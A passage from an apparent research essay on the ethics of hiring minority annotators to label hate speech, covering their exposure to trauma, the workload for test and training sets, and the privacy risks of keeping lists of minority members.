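Recruiting ingroup annotators means paying people who already receive abuse to read more of it, for a product that may mainly benefit others. Wong cites growing evidence that content moderators get little mental health support and suffer secondary trauma, which is psychological harm from repeated exposure to other people's suffering or cruelty. Díaz and colleagues add that confidentiality agreements often stop moderators from discussing what they have seen, even to get help. Moderators may spend whole working days on such material, so the evidence applies less to someone who labels comments for an hour. Unlike ingroup annotators, though, moderators also read material that is not about their own group. The imaginary project recruits people who have experienced online harassment, and its builders warn them that the task could bring back past trauma.

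The benefit to these communities is uncertain. Wong reports that the most cited paper on hate speech detection had 2,861 citations on Google Scholar but only two in Overton, a database of policy documents from 188 countries. Policy citations are a crude measure, since a platform can use a dataset without any government citing it. Still, dataset builders who ask Muslims to read anti-Muslim abuse should be able to tell them who will use the data.

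Excluding minority annotators to protect them from abusive content would be worse than including them. They would lose paid work they might have chosen, and other people would decide what counts as an attack on them. They would also still see the abuse that a poor detector misses, without pay or warning. The risk of harm is a better reason to collect fewer labels from minority annotators and use those labels well.

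The burden on annotators depends heavily on what the labels are for. Suppose there are 60 Muslim annotators and three of them read each comment. For a test set with 400 toxic comments, enough to estimate recall fairly precisely, each annotator would read 20 of them. For a training set with 12,000 toxic comments, each would read 600. With only six annotators, the figures would be 200 and 6,000. When the group is very small, a dataset builder should therefore use the available labels for testing first, and limit both the number of toxic comments each person reads and the proportion of toxic comments in the sample.

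### Lists of minority members

Even a well-run project creates a list of people who belong to a minority, and a leak would be as dangerous for them as for people whose identity a platform had inferred. McCullough and Villeneuve warn that collecting too much data from a marginalised group can expand surveillance of it. The danger depends on the country, and it could change after annotators consent if they move or the law changes.

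Deleting the list of annotators and their demographic groups is the safest option, but dataset builders have a reason to keep it, because screening for new annotators costs more the smaller the group is. Builders are therefore most tempted to keep a permanent list for the smallest groups, whose members are also the easiest to identify.

A community organisation that already knows its members can invite them to annotate without creating a new register. It should not see who gave which labels, since an annotator may not want community leaders to know that she found a joke about her religion harmless. The dataset builder needs the labels and confirmation that the annotators are members, but not their names. If the organisation also handles payment, neither side has to hold both the names and the labels.
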